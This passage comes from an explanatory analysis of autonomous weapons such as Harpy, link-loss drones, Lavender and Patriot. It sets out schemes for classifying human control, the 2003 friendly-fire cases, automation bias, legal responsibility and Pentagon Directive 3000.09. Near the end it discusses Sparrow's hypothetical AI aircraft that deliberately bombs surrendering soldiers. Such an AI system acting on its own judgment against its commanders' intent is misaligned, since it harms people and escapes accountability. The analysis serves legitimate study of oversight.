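With Harpy, the situation has much more time to change after the operators make their decisions. They choose an area, a route and the kinds of radar to attack. The weapon flies to the area, switches on a seeker that detects radar signals, and dives at a radar of a chosen kind. A later model, the Harpy NG, can stay in the air for nine hours. It can also be programmed with rules for ranking targets, and moves on to secondary targets if it doesn't find the preferred ones.

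Harpy is out of the loop because the human input, choosing an area and a target type, comes before the weapon starts selecting and attacking a target. If such choices counted as input "at some stage", every weapon, even a landmine, would be in the loop, and SIPRI's third category would be empty.

The operators' choices still matter a great deal. Suppose an officer knows of a single enemy radar in an area of 5 by 5 km and sends a Harpy there for 20 minutes. Another officer sends a Harpy NG over an area of 50 by 50 km for nine hours, to attack whatever radar appears. Multiplying area by time gives a rough measure of how much room there is for surprises:

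- first officer: 25 km² × ⅓ hour ≈ 8.3
- second officer: 2,500 km² × 9 hours = 22,500

The second mission covers 2,700 times as much space as the first. The officer in the first mission has practically chosen the target, while the officer in the second may never learn what the weapon attacked. Both weapons operate with the human out of the loop, and both are at level 8 for "act" and level 6 on the Navy scale.

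The measure is crude because a square kilometre of city is less predictable than one of desert. Boulanin and Verbruggen recommend that diplomats discuss the complexity of the area as well as the loitering time and the human's role while the weapon circles. The surroundings matter because a radar signal shows only that a radar is working. Existing targeting software can't tell whether civilians are near the target, so if someone moved the radar next to a hospital after launch, a Harpy would not detect the change.

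The Harop, an upgraded Harpy, also has a mode in which an operator watches through its sensors and can abort the attack. Azerbaijan reportedly used this mode in Nagorno-Karabakh in April 2016 to hit six Armenian targets, including a bus full of volunteers. An operator using this mode could have aborted the attack on the bus, but we can't tell from the mode alone what the operator saw or why they let the attack go ahead.

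### Drones in Ukraine that lose their link

In *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, an opinion piece from 2026, SIPRI researcher Alexander Blanchard writes that autonomous weapons are causing casualties every day in the war between Russia and Ukraine. He doesn't name the weapons, but he says they appeal partly because a drone that needs no operator can, in theory, keep working where it has lost its signal. Some drones in Ukraine use autonomy only for the last part of an attack. A pilot flies the drone towards a target, and if jamming cuts the link, software steers it the rest of the way.

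Suppose a pilot marks a military truck when the drone is 800 metres away from it. The drone flies at 20 metres per second, so it will arrive in 40 seconds. After 10 seconds, the link between the pilot and the drone fails. The truck then stops beside a crowded bus, and nobody can call off the attack during the remaining 30 seconds.

The drone fits two of SIPRI's levels. It is "in the loop" because it required human input, and "out of the loop" because the human can no longer intervene. "In the loop" is the better classification, as it is for an ordinary guided missile, because a person selected this truck and ordered the attack. The drone also gets a low number, 3, on NASA's scale because the pilot approved the attack before the software carried it out. On the Navy scale, steering towards a marked object is a limited control task, much like holding a ship's heading. All three schemes therefore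 rate the drone as under more human control than Phalanx, although Phalanx's crew may be able to stop an attack already under way and the drone's pilot can't.

If the software loses sight of the truck and picks another one, the machine has selected the target and no human can stop it, so the drone is now classed as out of the loop and at "act" level 8. Investigators may be unable to tell the two cases apart by examining the wreckage. They would need a record of what the pilot marked and what the drone was tracking when it hit.

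### Lavender

Lavender is Israeli software that recommends people as targets. It reportedly analysed data on 2.3 million residents of Gaza and generated up to 37,000 potential targets, figures that *Algorithmic Targeting in the Iranian–Israeli Confrontation* (Faris, 2026) takes from earlier publications. People carry out the strikes with separate weapons, and Faris groups Lavender with systems that require human authorisation.

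Human control is therefore high under all three schemes. The human is in the loop, the software is at "act" level 3 at most, and on the Navy scale it only assists a person. The software could be at a higher level in NASA's other columns. For example, a program that ranks people and shows the reviewer a short list without reasons would be at level 7 for deciding. In Sharkey's terms, it matters whether reviewers choose from a list or just approve the names they receive.

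Faris argues that the number of possible attacks a system produces, compared with the time people need to examine them, limits human control more than the sophistication of the algorithm does. Some arithmetic with invented review times shows why. Suppose ten officers each spend ten hours a day checking 37,000 names:

| Time per name | Total work | Time for ten officers |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 18,500 hours | 185 days |
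| 30 seconds | about 308 hours | about 3 days |

In both rows, a human approves every name. An officer with 30 minutes could look for evidence that the software had confused two people with similar names, while an officer with 30 seconds could do little more than read the recommendation. By setting a one-week deadline for the whole list, an army limits how carefully its officers can check it.

This doesn't prove that any particular approval was careless. Faris works from public sources and does not try to link specific attacks to specific systems. To judge an approval, one would need to know how long the officer took, what the screen showed and how often officers rejected a name.

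### Two aircraft in 2003

The Patriot incidents of 2003 are much better documented. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three crew members.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry. As the Tornado began its descent, Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Patriot crew saw a missile symbol coming straight towards them. They sent an IFF signal, received no answer and fired in self-defence.

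The inquiry found eight contributory factors, including these:

- The programmers had based the criteria for anti-radiation missiles on the many types available worldwide, instead of on those that Iraq was known to have. The criteria were so broad that a descending Tornado met them.
- The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used.
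- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery, so they had a poor picture of the air traffic around them.
- The Army had trained crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and had taught them little about recognising false alarms.

US Central Command, which ran the war, also investigated. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), its officials attributed the mistaken identification to the failure of the Tornado's IFF, and its investigators concluded that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but criticised the rules for not protecting friendly aircraft.

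The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, which is a long time for air defence. Britain's Rapier system needs only six seconds from detecting a target to launching a missile. A longer veto window would have helped the crew only if they had learned something new during it. The inquiry thought they probably would have, because the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

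Patriot's mode therefore matters, because if the battery needed an order to fire, the crew could have saved the Tornado by doing nothing, but in automatic mode they would have had to stop the battery from firing. The Ministry of Defence writes that the crew launched the missile, while Hawley blames the Army's reliance on automatic mode for both incidents, so the crew could have been in or on the loop.

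After this incident, commanders wanted an additional check before any launch. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until a person returned them to ready. This nominally put a human back in the loop.

On 2 April, a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot who was flying his F/A-18 back to an aircraft carrier. Hawley explains how the new arrangement failed. Radar interference made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer in charge at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare for an attack, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker searched for the ballistic missile and found the F/A-18.

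A human input was necessary, as SIPRI's definition of "in the loop" requires, but according to Hawley, nobody decided to attack. The officer either did not know what his order would do or forgot under pressure.

Other accounts of the incident differ somewhat. The Washington Post (2004) reported Central Command's conclusion that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile. According to Hawley, they were reacting to a false track, and the crew that fired may not have known at the time that they had hit an aircraft. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that soldiers violated standard launch procedures, though the published summary gave no details, but Hawley thinks the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer because he could have aborted the missile in flight, a judgment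 Hawley considers hindsight.

### Why crews trusted the system

Crews had some reason to trust Patriot. The Defense Science Board (2005) judged its missile defence in the war a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight successes and one probable success. But the board also counted 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft, more than 4,000 for each of those missiles.

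With so many friendly aircraft, even a very accurate system produces a worrying share of false alarms. Suppose the software recognised every missile and mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. It would produce nine correct alarms and about four false ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be wrong. In the war, Patriot hit two friendly aircraft, only one for every 20,500 flights, but they made up 18 percent of its 11 engagements.

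The board concluded that largely automatic operation, with operators trained to trust the software, suited heavy missile attacks but not these conditions. It called for more operator control, supported by new software, displays and training. It also found that encrypted IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. An Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) likewise said that too few aircraft had been identified in past tests.

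According to Government Executive, the briefing recommended manual operation and said, "Every effort must be made to avoid autonomous fire units." "Autonomous" here may describe a battery that works without close contact with its headquarters, as it does in the British inquiry, rather than one that fires automatically. A battery could be autonomous in the British sense even if a soldier approved every shot.

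The Air Force, which controlled the Patriot units, soon imposed much tighter human control by forbidding them to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for this procedure, so the order effectively put Patriot out of action, but luckily there were no more missiles to shoot down.

### Automation bias and vigilance

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly. Hawley uses the related term "automation misuse" for unwarranted trust in a system. He reports that the Army Research Laboratory's investigation identified automation misuse as a major contributor to the Patriot incidents. He had warned the Army about such problems in a 1992 paper, and after the war a member of the investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

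Trust was only part of the problem, because people also find it very hard to stay alert while nothing unusual happens. The general who asked for the laboratory's help described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People also practise less when a machine does the work, so they are slower to notice a fault and take over. Hawley concludes that it may be unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. In his experience, officials said that Patriot was under "positive human control" even when this meant little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

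Better training helps, but it must include difficult and misleading cases. After 2003, the Army taught operators to question Patriot's classifications and gave them exercises based on the two incidents. Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Army had not made the training much longer and that operators still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. Similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events didn't follow the script.

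People can also make mistakes when the machine is right. In 1988, the US warship Vincennes shot down the airliner Iran Air Flight 655. According to reports that Boulanin and Verbruggen cite, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed that the aircraft was climbing and sending signals on a civilian frequency. The crew, under stress and expecting an attack, believed that a fighter was descending towards them. They were in the loop, since they made the decision to fire. Their mistake was not automation bias, because they would have done better to trust the system's data.

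In December 2024, the US cruiser Gettysburg shot down a US Navy fighter over the Red Sea. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, many problems contributed, some of them systemic.

### Measuring what the human does

Accidents like these show that a person in or on the loop can fail to prevent a mistaken attack, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because there is rarely an inquiry when an operator correctly rejects a false alarm. Hawley mentions stories of near misses with Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War, but nobody can calculate a success rate from them.

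Two rates would describe an operator's performance much better than a category does. One is how often the operator stops the machine when it is wrong, and the other is how often the operator stops it when it is right. Suppose two crews each supervise a system that gives 1,000 alarms, of which 950 are enemy missiles and 50 are friendly aircraft:

| | Crew A | Crew B |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly aircraft saved by a veto | 40 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
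| Friendly aircraft the system fires at | 10 | 48 |
| Enemy missiles let through by a veto | 10 of 950 | 0 of 950 |

Both crews are on the loop, and their weapons have the same levels on the NASA and Navy scales. Crew A has more influence over what happens, but its vetoes let ten missiles through. Whether the added influence justifies this depends on what the missiles would hit. Hawley also warns that operators who trust the machine too little can be overwhelmed in a mass attack.

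A controlled experiment could estimate these rates without waiting for an accident. Researchers could show trained operators recorded radar tracks, give only some operators the machine's classifications, and make a few of those classifications wrong. If operators who saw a wrong classification made more mistakes than those who saw no classification, the difference would measure automation bias. The wrong classifications would have to be rare and the shifts long, because operators who expect an error every few minutes are more alert than a real crew on a quiet night.

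## What the schemes imply for legal responsibility

None of the three schemes is a legal rule, and no court would convict or acquit anyone just because a weapon was at a particular level. After an unlawful attack, the law may hold several parties responsible: the state, the person who carried out the attack, their commander and the company that made the weapon. The accuser has to prove different things about each, so whether someone could have stopped the weapon matters a great deal in some cases and hardly at all in others.

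### The state

A state is responsible for an attack if the attack counts as the state's own conduct and breaches one of its international obligations. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out this test in 2001. The first part is usually easy to prove for armed forces, because Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, makes a state responsible for everything their members do. A responsible state owes reparation for the harm, even if no individual soldier is found guilty.

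A weapon's level of autonomy does not change which state is legally responsible for an attack. A 2021 UN report described Libyan government forces using the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone that had no data link to an operator at the time, against convoys and retreating fighters. According to Just Security, some analysts concluded that the drone had been fully autonomous, which its manufacturer disputes. If one of those attacks broke the law, Libya would be responsible whether or not the drone was fully autonomous.

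The level can still matter indirectly, because some obligations depend on what people knew or could have done. Proportionality concerns the civilian harm attackers expect, and attackers only have to take feasible precautions. If a well-tested weapon failed in a way no one could have foreseen, the state might deny breaking any rule. Lawyers disagree about how far an honest mistake excuses an attack on civilians.

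Getting a state to pay can be difficult. After the Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice. The two governments settled in 1996, and the United States paid $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without accepting legal liability. Faris cites the argument that state responsibility, which requires no individual fault, is an underused remedy for harm by autonomous weapons.

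### The person who carries out the attack

Convicting a person of a war crime is much harder, because prosecutors have to prove what was in that person's mind. The statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC) includes two crimes that are especially relevant here:

- *Attacking civilians*: the accused intentionally directed an attack against civilians who were taking no direct part in the fighting.
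- *Causing excessive harm*: the accused intentionally launched an attack, knowing that it would cause civilian harm clearly excessive in relation to the military advantage they anticipated.

The ICC requires both intent and knowledge, unless a crime has its own rule. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will occur "in the ordinary course of events". Carelessness is not enough, and a mistake about the facts can rule out the crime.

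Suppose an officer sends a Harpy to destroy a minor radar and knows that the radar stands against the wall of a crowded hospital. The officer could be guilty of causing excessive harm, even though the weapon finds the radar by itself and nobody can call it back. If the enemy moved the radar to the hospital after launch, the officer would have lacked the knowledge required for guilt.

Some other laws do not require intent. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted that recklessness was enough for the crime of attacking civilians, and American military law punishes soldiers who neglect their duties. After the loss of the Navy jet in 2003, for example, an Army board recommended a reprimand, which is a disciplinary penalty and requires no proof of a war crime.

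### The commander

A commander who orders a crime is responsible in much the same way as the person who carries it out. Commanders can also be guilty because of what they failed to do. For this, the ICC's prosecutors must prove that:

- the commander had effective control over the forces involved
- those forces committed a crime
- the commander knew about it, or should have known in the circumstances
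- the commander failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish it
- the crime resulted from the commander's failure to control the forces properly.

Command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate, and a machine can't commit one. This limits its use for autonomous weapons, even though its "should have known" standard is easier to meet than intent. If a soldier knowingly leaves an unsupervised sentry gun pointing at a road full of refugees, a commander who ignores this can be guilty too. If the gun fires at the refugees because of a software fault the soldier didn't know about, there may be no crime for the commander to have prevented.

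The same difficulty arises when the tank formation scatters before the drone swarm arrives. Just Security considers it unclear whether or how the commander who approved the original attack would bear command responsibility if the drones then searched for the tanks one by one and broke the law. Prosecutors would probably do better to examine the commander's own decision to launch the swarm. They would need to show what the commander knew about how the drones would behave if the tanks scattered.

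### The manufacturer

The ICC tries people, not companies. An executive could be guilty of aiding a war crime, but the court's statute generally requires prosecutors to prove that the executive acted for the purpose of facilitating the crime. Selling a weapon that later malfunctions falls far short of that requirement.

Victims can try a civil claim instead. They typically have to prove that the product was defective when it left the manufacturer and that the defect caused their injury. They do not have to prove that the manufacturer controlled the weapon during the attack, and they do not always have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

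In the United States, however, makers of military equipment have strong legal protection. Under a 1988 Supreme Court decision, *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a company can escape liability for a design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the company warned the government of dangers it knew about and the government did not. American law also bars many claims that arise from combat. In 1992, a federal appeals court rejected a suit by relatives of passengers on Flight 655 against the United States and companies that helped build the Aegis system.

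Detailed levels could affect the contractor's defence. An instruction to "keep a human on the loop" leaves the engineers to choose how long the operator has to veto an action, whereas "Act level 4, with a veto window of five seconds" is a precise specification. If the government approved that specification after hearing that operators need eight seconds, the manufacturer could point out that the government made the dangerous choice.

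### Legal review before use

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This duty applies before anyone fires the weapon. The campaign group Article 36 is named after this provision, although the provision does not require meaningful human control. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Pentagon policy requires legal reviews of its weapons.

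Reviewers check whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether the weapon would cause unnecessary suffering, and whether it is indiscriminate by nature. They judge it by its normal or expected use. A weapon is indiscriminate if its users can't aim it at a specific military target or can't limit its effects as the law requires.

A weapon's level of autonomy doesn't settle whether its use is lawful. The Super aEgis II sentry gun's software can't distinguish soldiers from civilians, so its unsupervised mode might be lawful in a fenced military zone that no civilian can enter, but not beside a village. Legal reviewers would have to examine each mode separately and set conditions on where soldiers may use it. With a program like Lavender, they would also need to know how many officers check the names and how much time they have. Faris argues that the legal tests concern human decisions, so a review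 of the machine alone would miss much of what matters.

Software makes the review harder because it can change after approval. An update might make the weapon miss fewer tanks but misidentify more buses as tanks. The weapon's category and level would stay the same, but the original review would no longer describe how the weapon behaves.

States generally don't have to publish their reviews, so outsiders can rarely check them. A favourable review doesn't make later attacks lawful, since soldiers can misuse a lawful weapon.

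### Does a higher level mean less responsibility?

It is tempting to reason from levels to responsibility like this:

1. Responsibility requires control.
2. A higher level of autonomy means less human control.
3. So a higher level of autonomy means less human responsibility.

The first premise is ambiguous. "Control" could mean the ability to stop an attack already under way, or the power to decide whether to use a weapon, where and for how long. Responsibility doesn't require the ability to stop an attack. A soldier who fires a bullet can't stop it but is no less responsible for it. An officer who sends a Harpy NG over 2,500 square kilometres for nine hours has the second kind of control. Because the officer can't correct that decision later, the duty to take precautions is especially strong before launch.

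Even in this wider sense, control is not always necessary for legal responsibility. A state can be responsible for an attack that its leaders did not order and could not have stopped, and a manufacturer can be liable for a defect years after it delivered the weapon.

The second premise is only roughly true. On NASA's scale, an operator at "act" level 5 who has 65 seconds to veto a shot has more control than one at level 4 who has 5 seconds.

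The conclusion wouldn't follow even if both premises were true, because "requires" sets only a minimum. Voting may require a person to be at least 18, but a 60-year-old doesn't get more votes than a 20-year-old. Similarly, losing some control removes responsibility only if the person no longer has enough control. An operator, a commander and a state can also all be fully responsible for the same attack, because responsibility is not a fixed amount divided among them.

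The argument is much stronger when it concerns criminal intent, because the earlier and more general the last human decision is, the harder it becomes to prove that anyone intended or knew about a particular harm. A soldier who shoots at a bus can usually see that it is a bus, but an officer who set a missile to search for armoured vehicles may know nothing about the bus it hits.

Suppose each missile has a 2 percent chance of hitting a civilian vehicle by mistake, and an officer who knows this launches 200 of them at different targets. On average, 200 × 0.02 = 4 missiles will hit civilian vehicles. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one such hit is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98 percent. The officer can then be almost certain that the campaign will hit at least one civilian vehicle, even though any single launch is unlikely to.

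This probably isn't the crime of attacking civilians, because the officer wants every missile to hit a military target. It could be the crime of causing excessive harm if the officer knew the harm would be clearly excessive. Much would then depend on whether a court treated the launches as one attack or as 200. A person firing 200 aimed shots could pose the same problem, but software makes it easier to measure an error rate in advance and repeat the error many times.

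The other case in which the argument has force is when a weapon does something that its users, commanders and designers had no reason to expect. Prosecutors will then struggle to prove knowledge, or even that a commander should have known. Philosophers discuss such cases as "responsibility gaps".

A highly autonomous weapon can still be predictable. A landmine is at "act" level 8, and everyone knows what it will do when someone steps on it. A drone that learns from experience might recommend a bizarre target even though it is at level 3 and needs approval to fire. An officer who deploys a weapon knowing that nobody can predict its behaviour may be reckless, which would be enough for liability under some laws but probably not under the ICC's usual standard.

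### What an investigator could learn from each scheme

Suppose a supervised weapon destroys an ambulance. SIPRI's categories help investigators find out who could have intervened. If a human was on the loop, an operator could have stopped the weapon, and investigators can ask why the operator didn't. If humans were out of the loop, investigators would look at the people who launched it. They need to know which category applied at the time of the attack, because a broken radio link can change it.

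NASA's scale helps establish what the operator could have known. Depending on the level for observing, the computer might have shown an image of the red cross on the roof, filtered it out, or shown only that the program was running. An operator who saw the red cross and let the weapon continue is in a very different legal position from one who saw only that the program was running. The "decide" column also covers whether the computer gave reasons for ranking the ambulance as a target.

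The Navy scale directs attention to who activated the system and for what task. At level 4, someone gave the weapon a general permission, such as "attack vehicles on the northern road until noon". Investigators can ask who gave it and whether that person knew that ambulances used the road. At level 5, the weapon might have started the activity itself, in which case investigators would want to know who had allowed it to do so.

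All three schemes describe how a weapon is supposed to work, so a level is at best a guide to what evidence to look for. Proof of what happened has to come from records of the mode, the state of the link, the images on the screen, the orders, and the time of each event. Without these records, even the basic classification can remain in dispute, as with the Kargu-2.

### Directive 3000.09: categories with official effect

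The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 shows what happens when a government attaches consequences to categories of this kind. The original, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), introduced three categories, and the revision, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), kept them with small changes:

- A *semi-autonomous* weapon should attack only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. It may find, track and rank potential targets, choose when to fire and home in.
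- An *autonomous* weapon can select and attack targets by itself once activated.
- An *operator-supervised autonomous* weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operator can intervene and end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". In 2012 the Pentagon called this category "human-supervised".

The Pentagon's phrase about unacceptable damage gives supervision a purpose that SIPRI's definition lacks. On the imaginary ship, the operator is always 3 seconds too late to make an informed veto. SIPRI's label could still apply to the weapon, but it arguably wouldn't be operator-supervised in the Pentagon's sense, because the operator can't reliably prevent unacceptable damage.

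The 2023 text also narrows the semi-autonomous category by defining a "specific target group", which can be a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a particular model of tank. A missile that searches an area for any tank of that model is therefore autonomous, even if an operator chose the model.

In all three categories, commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which doesn't require them to approve each attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published before the 2023 revision, notes that the Directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop. Just Security reports that in 2016 American diplomats described the standard as deliberately vague, because the right amount of judgment depends on the situation.

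### Which weapons need senior review

A weapon's category helps determine who must approve it. Three senior officials must approve autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The official responsible for research joins them for the first, and the official responsible for acquisition joins them for the second.

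Before development, officials check that the design allows for appropriate human judgment, takes account of risks to people and objects that are not targets, and keeps attacks within the time and area that commanders intend. If the weapon can't stay within these limits, it must end the attack or prompt an operator for input. Before fielding, they check the test results, the training and the controls, and whether engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly after it behaves in unintended ways. Each stage includes a legal review.

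Four kinds of weapon are exempt from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with personnel, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target objects and not people
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed craft, again only against objects
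- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against objects, such as some forms of jamming.

The exemption for defending uncrewed craft was new in 2023. Exempt weapons still have to pass tests, ordinary procurement checks and a legal review. The Directive does not cover some weapons, including mines, cyber weapons, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator guides by hand.

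The table applies the 2023 rules to weapons from earlier sections, as if the Pentagon were acquiring each of them as a new system.

| Weapon | Pentagon category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx on a crewed ship | Operator-supervised | No |
| Patriot with an automatic mode, defending a base | Operator-supervised | Probably not |
| Super aEgis II with all three modes | Autonomous | Yes |
| Brimstone with an area-search mode | Autonomous | Yes |
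| Harpy | Autonomous | Yes |
| Drone that loses its link but can follow only the truck its pilot chose | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Landmine | Outside the Directive | No |
| Lavender | Probably outside, because it is not itself a weapon | No |

The Super aEgis II would need senior review because it has an autonomous mode, even if soldiers planned to have an operator fire it most of the time. The 2012 text had a separate rule for lost links that covered semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms. The 2023 exemptions omit that rule, but if designers intended the drone to pick another truck after losing its link, it would still need review because it would have an autonomous mode.

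Patriot is the most troubling entry because "materiel" includes aircraft in American military usage, so the exemption for defence against objects can cover a weapon that fires at aircraft with people inside. A new system with an automatic mode like Patriot's, which was involved in the Navy pilot's death in 2003, could probably avoid senior review. The exemption exists because a base under missile attack may have no time for individual approvals, but friendly aircraft are still at risk.

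CSIS argues that the Directive's coverage of software is outdated and should extend to programs that select targets and direct other weapons, because the decisive choice may be made in those programs and not in the drone that carries the explosive. The change would cover software that can order an attack by itself, but not necessarily Lavender, which recommends targets for people to approve.

### What the Directive does for responsibility

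The Directive doesn't change who is guilty of a war crime. People who authorise, direct or operate these weapons must use appropriate care and comply with the law of war, whatever the weapon's category. But its reviews could produce useful evidence. If a review file recorded a 2 percent error rate in tests, the officials who approved the weapon could hardly claim that such errors were unforeseeable. A commander who used a weapon outside its approved conditions would also have to explain why.

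Investigators might have trouble getting these files. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that Pentagon officials don't discuss which weapons have been or will be reviewed.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 waiver provision explicitly excluded the legal review from this power. The 2023 provision drops that exclusion, although another paragraph still requires legal reviews of all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Section 1061 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* amended the law on notifying Congress about waivers to include provisions on legal reviews.

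### Changes in 2026

The status of the human-judgment requirement came into dispute in 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), a January Pentagon memo on AI "apparently removed" it. The memo doesn't seem to have amended the Directive itself, since in March the Congressional Research Service (2026) still gave January 2023 as the date of the Directive's latest update.

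The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, ordered a larger update of the Directive by September 3 and annual reviews after that, so newer rules may already have replaced those described above. The memorandum calls for AI that is "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. This definition is closer to having a human on the loop than in the loop. The memorandum's passage on commanders' accountability concerns censorship, surveillance and civil liberties, not responsibility for attacks.

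Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the speed of the update. In a letter to the defence secretary (Gallego, 2026), he asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment.

The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed putting much of the existing policy into law, which would make it harder for the Pentagon to change. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would require the human-judgment standard and the review process. Weapons would have to let operators intervene, provide adequate monitoring data, and record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would also have to keep a register of failures and near misses. Someone investigating the ambulance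 would need these records. The committee also wanted the Pentagon's operational testing office to make sure that the weapons work as expected in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

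## What the schemes imply for moral responsibility

Someone can deserve blame for an attack even if a court rightly acquits everyone involved. Carelessness alone is not a war crime at the ICC, but the families of people killed by a careless officer would be right to blame that officer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives the two usual conditions for moral blame. A person must have had enough control over the action and known enough about what they were doing. A sailor whose gun fires because of a short circuit lacks control. A sailor who fires at an airliner after every instrument has shown a missile has control but lacks knowledge. Ignorance is a poor excuse, however, if the sailor could easily have found out the truth.

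With weapons, the two conditions for moral responsibility, control and knowledge, overlap. Some philosophers treat knowledge as part of control, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*. The operator on the imaginary ship can press the veto button in time only by guessing what the object is.

### Sparrow's responsibility gap

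A responsibility gap is a harm for which nobody can fairly take the blame, because a machine made the decisive choice. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft run by artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. There is no targeting error. The machine has full knowledge of the situation and a reason for the attack, such as the cost of guarding prisoners. His argument that nobody should use such a weapon goes like this:

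1. A war can be just only if people can fairly hold someone responsible for the deaths in it.
2. They can't fairly blame the programmers, who could neither predict nor control what the machine chose to do.
3. They can't fairly blame the commander, whose orders did not determine the machine's choice.
4. They can't blame the machine, because nobody can punish it.
5. Nobody else is left to blame, so it is wrong to use the weapon.

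Sparrow bases the first premise mainly on respect for the enemy. If nobody answers for killing people, he writes, we treat the dead "like vermin", and their relatives never learn who was responsible and why. He allows for accidents, so a weapon fails this test only if it is *typically* impossible to hold anyone responsible for the deaths it causes.

Sparrow argues against blaming the programmers. They may have warned the army about the weapon's limits and, more importantly, a machine that learns from experience can make choices they never foresaw. He compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. He also argues that punishing the machine would require it to suffer in a way that could move us to sympathy or remorse, and that no foreseeable machine could. He likens such machines to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them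 fully but are too immature to bear the blame themselves.

Sparrow thought that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were still comparable to other long-range weapons that can go astray. A Harpy, which follows fixed rules, would therefore not create the responsibility gap he describes, even though it is out of the loop. He also saw a version of the problem where a human makes the final decision. A fighter pilot may shoot because software has marked an aircraft as hostile, and if the software was wrong, it is unclear how far the pilot is to blame. The gap therefore doesn't coincide with SIPRI's third category, because it depends largely on how well people can predict and check what the machine does, which the loop categories don't measure.

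### Who could fill the gap?

Robillard (2017), in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, distinguishes Sparrow's argument from worries about proliferation or abuse by governments, which depend on circumstances. If Sparrow is right, the weapons are wrong in principle. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects that conclusion, and *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) denies that autonomous AI causes a responsibility gap. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, suggest that much of this debate repeats older disputes about responsibility itself, especially about how much reactions such as resentment matter.

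The most direct reply is that the people who deploy a weapon are responsible for what it does. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but we blame the driver for drinking beforehand. Similarly, an officer who knows that a weapon is unpredictable and still sends it into a town has chosen to take that risk. Sparrow accepts this reasoning for artillery but finds it odd for "smart" weapons, because it treats their ability to choose targets as mere inaccuracy. But a weapon can choose well on average and still be too risky for a particular town, so Sparrow's objection doesn't excuse the officer.

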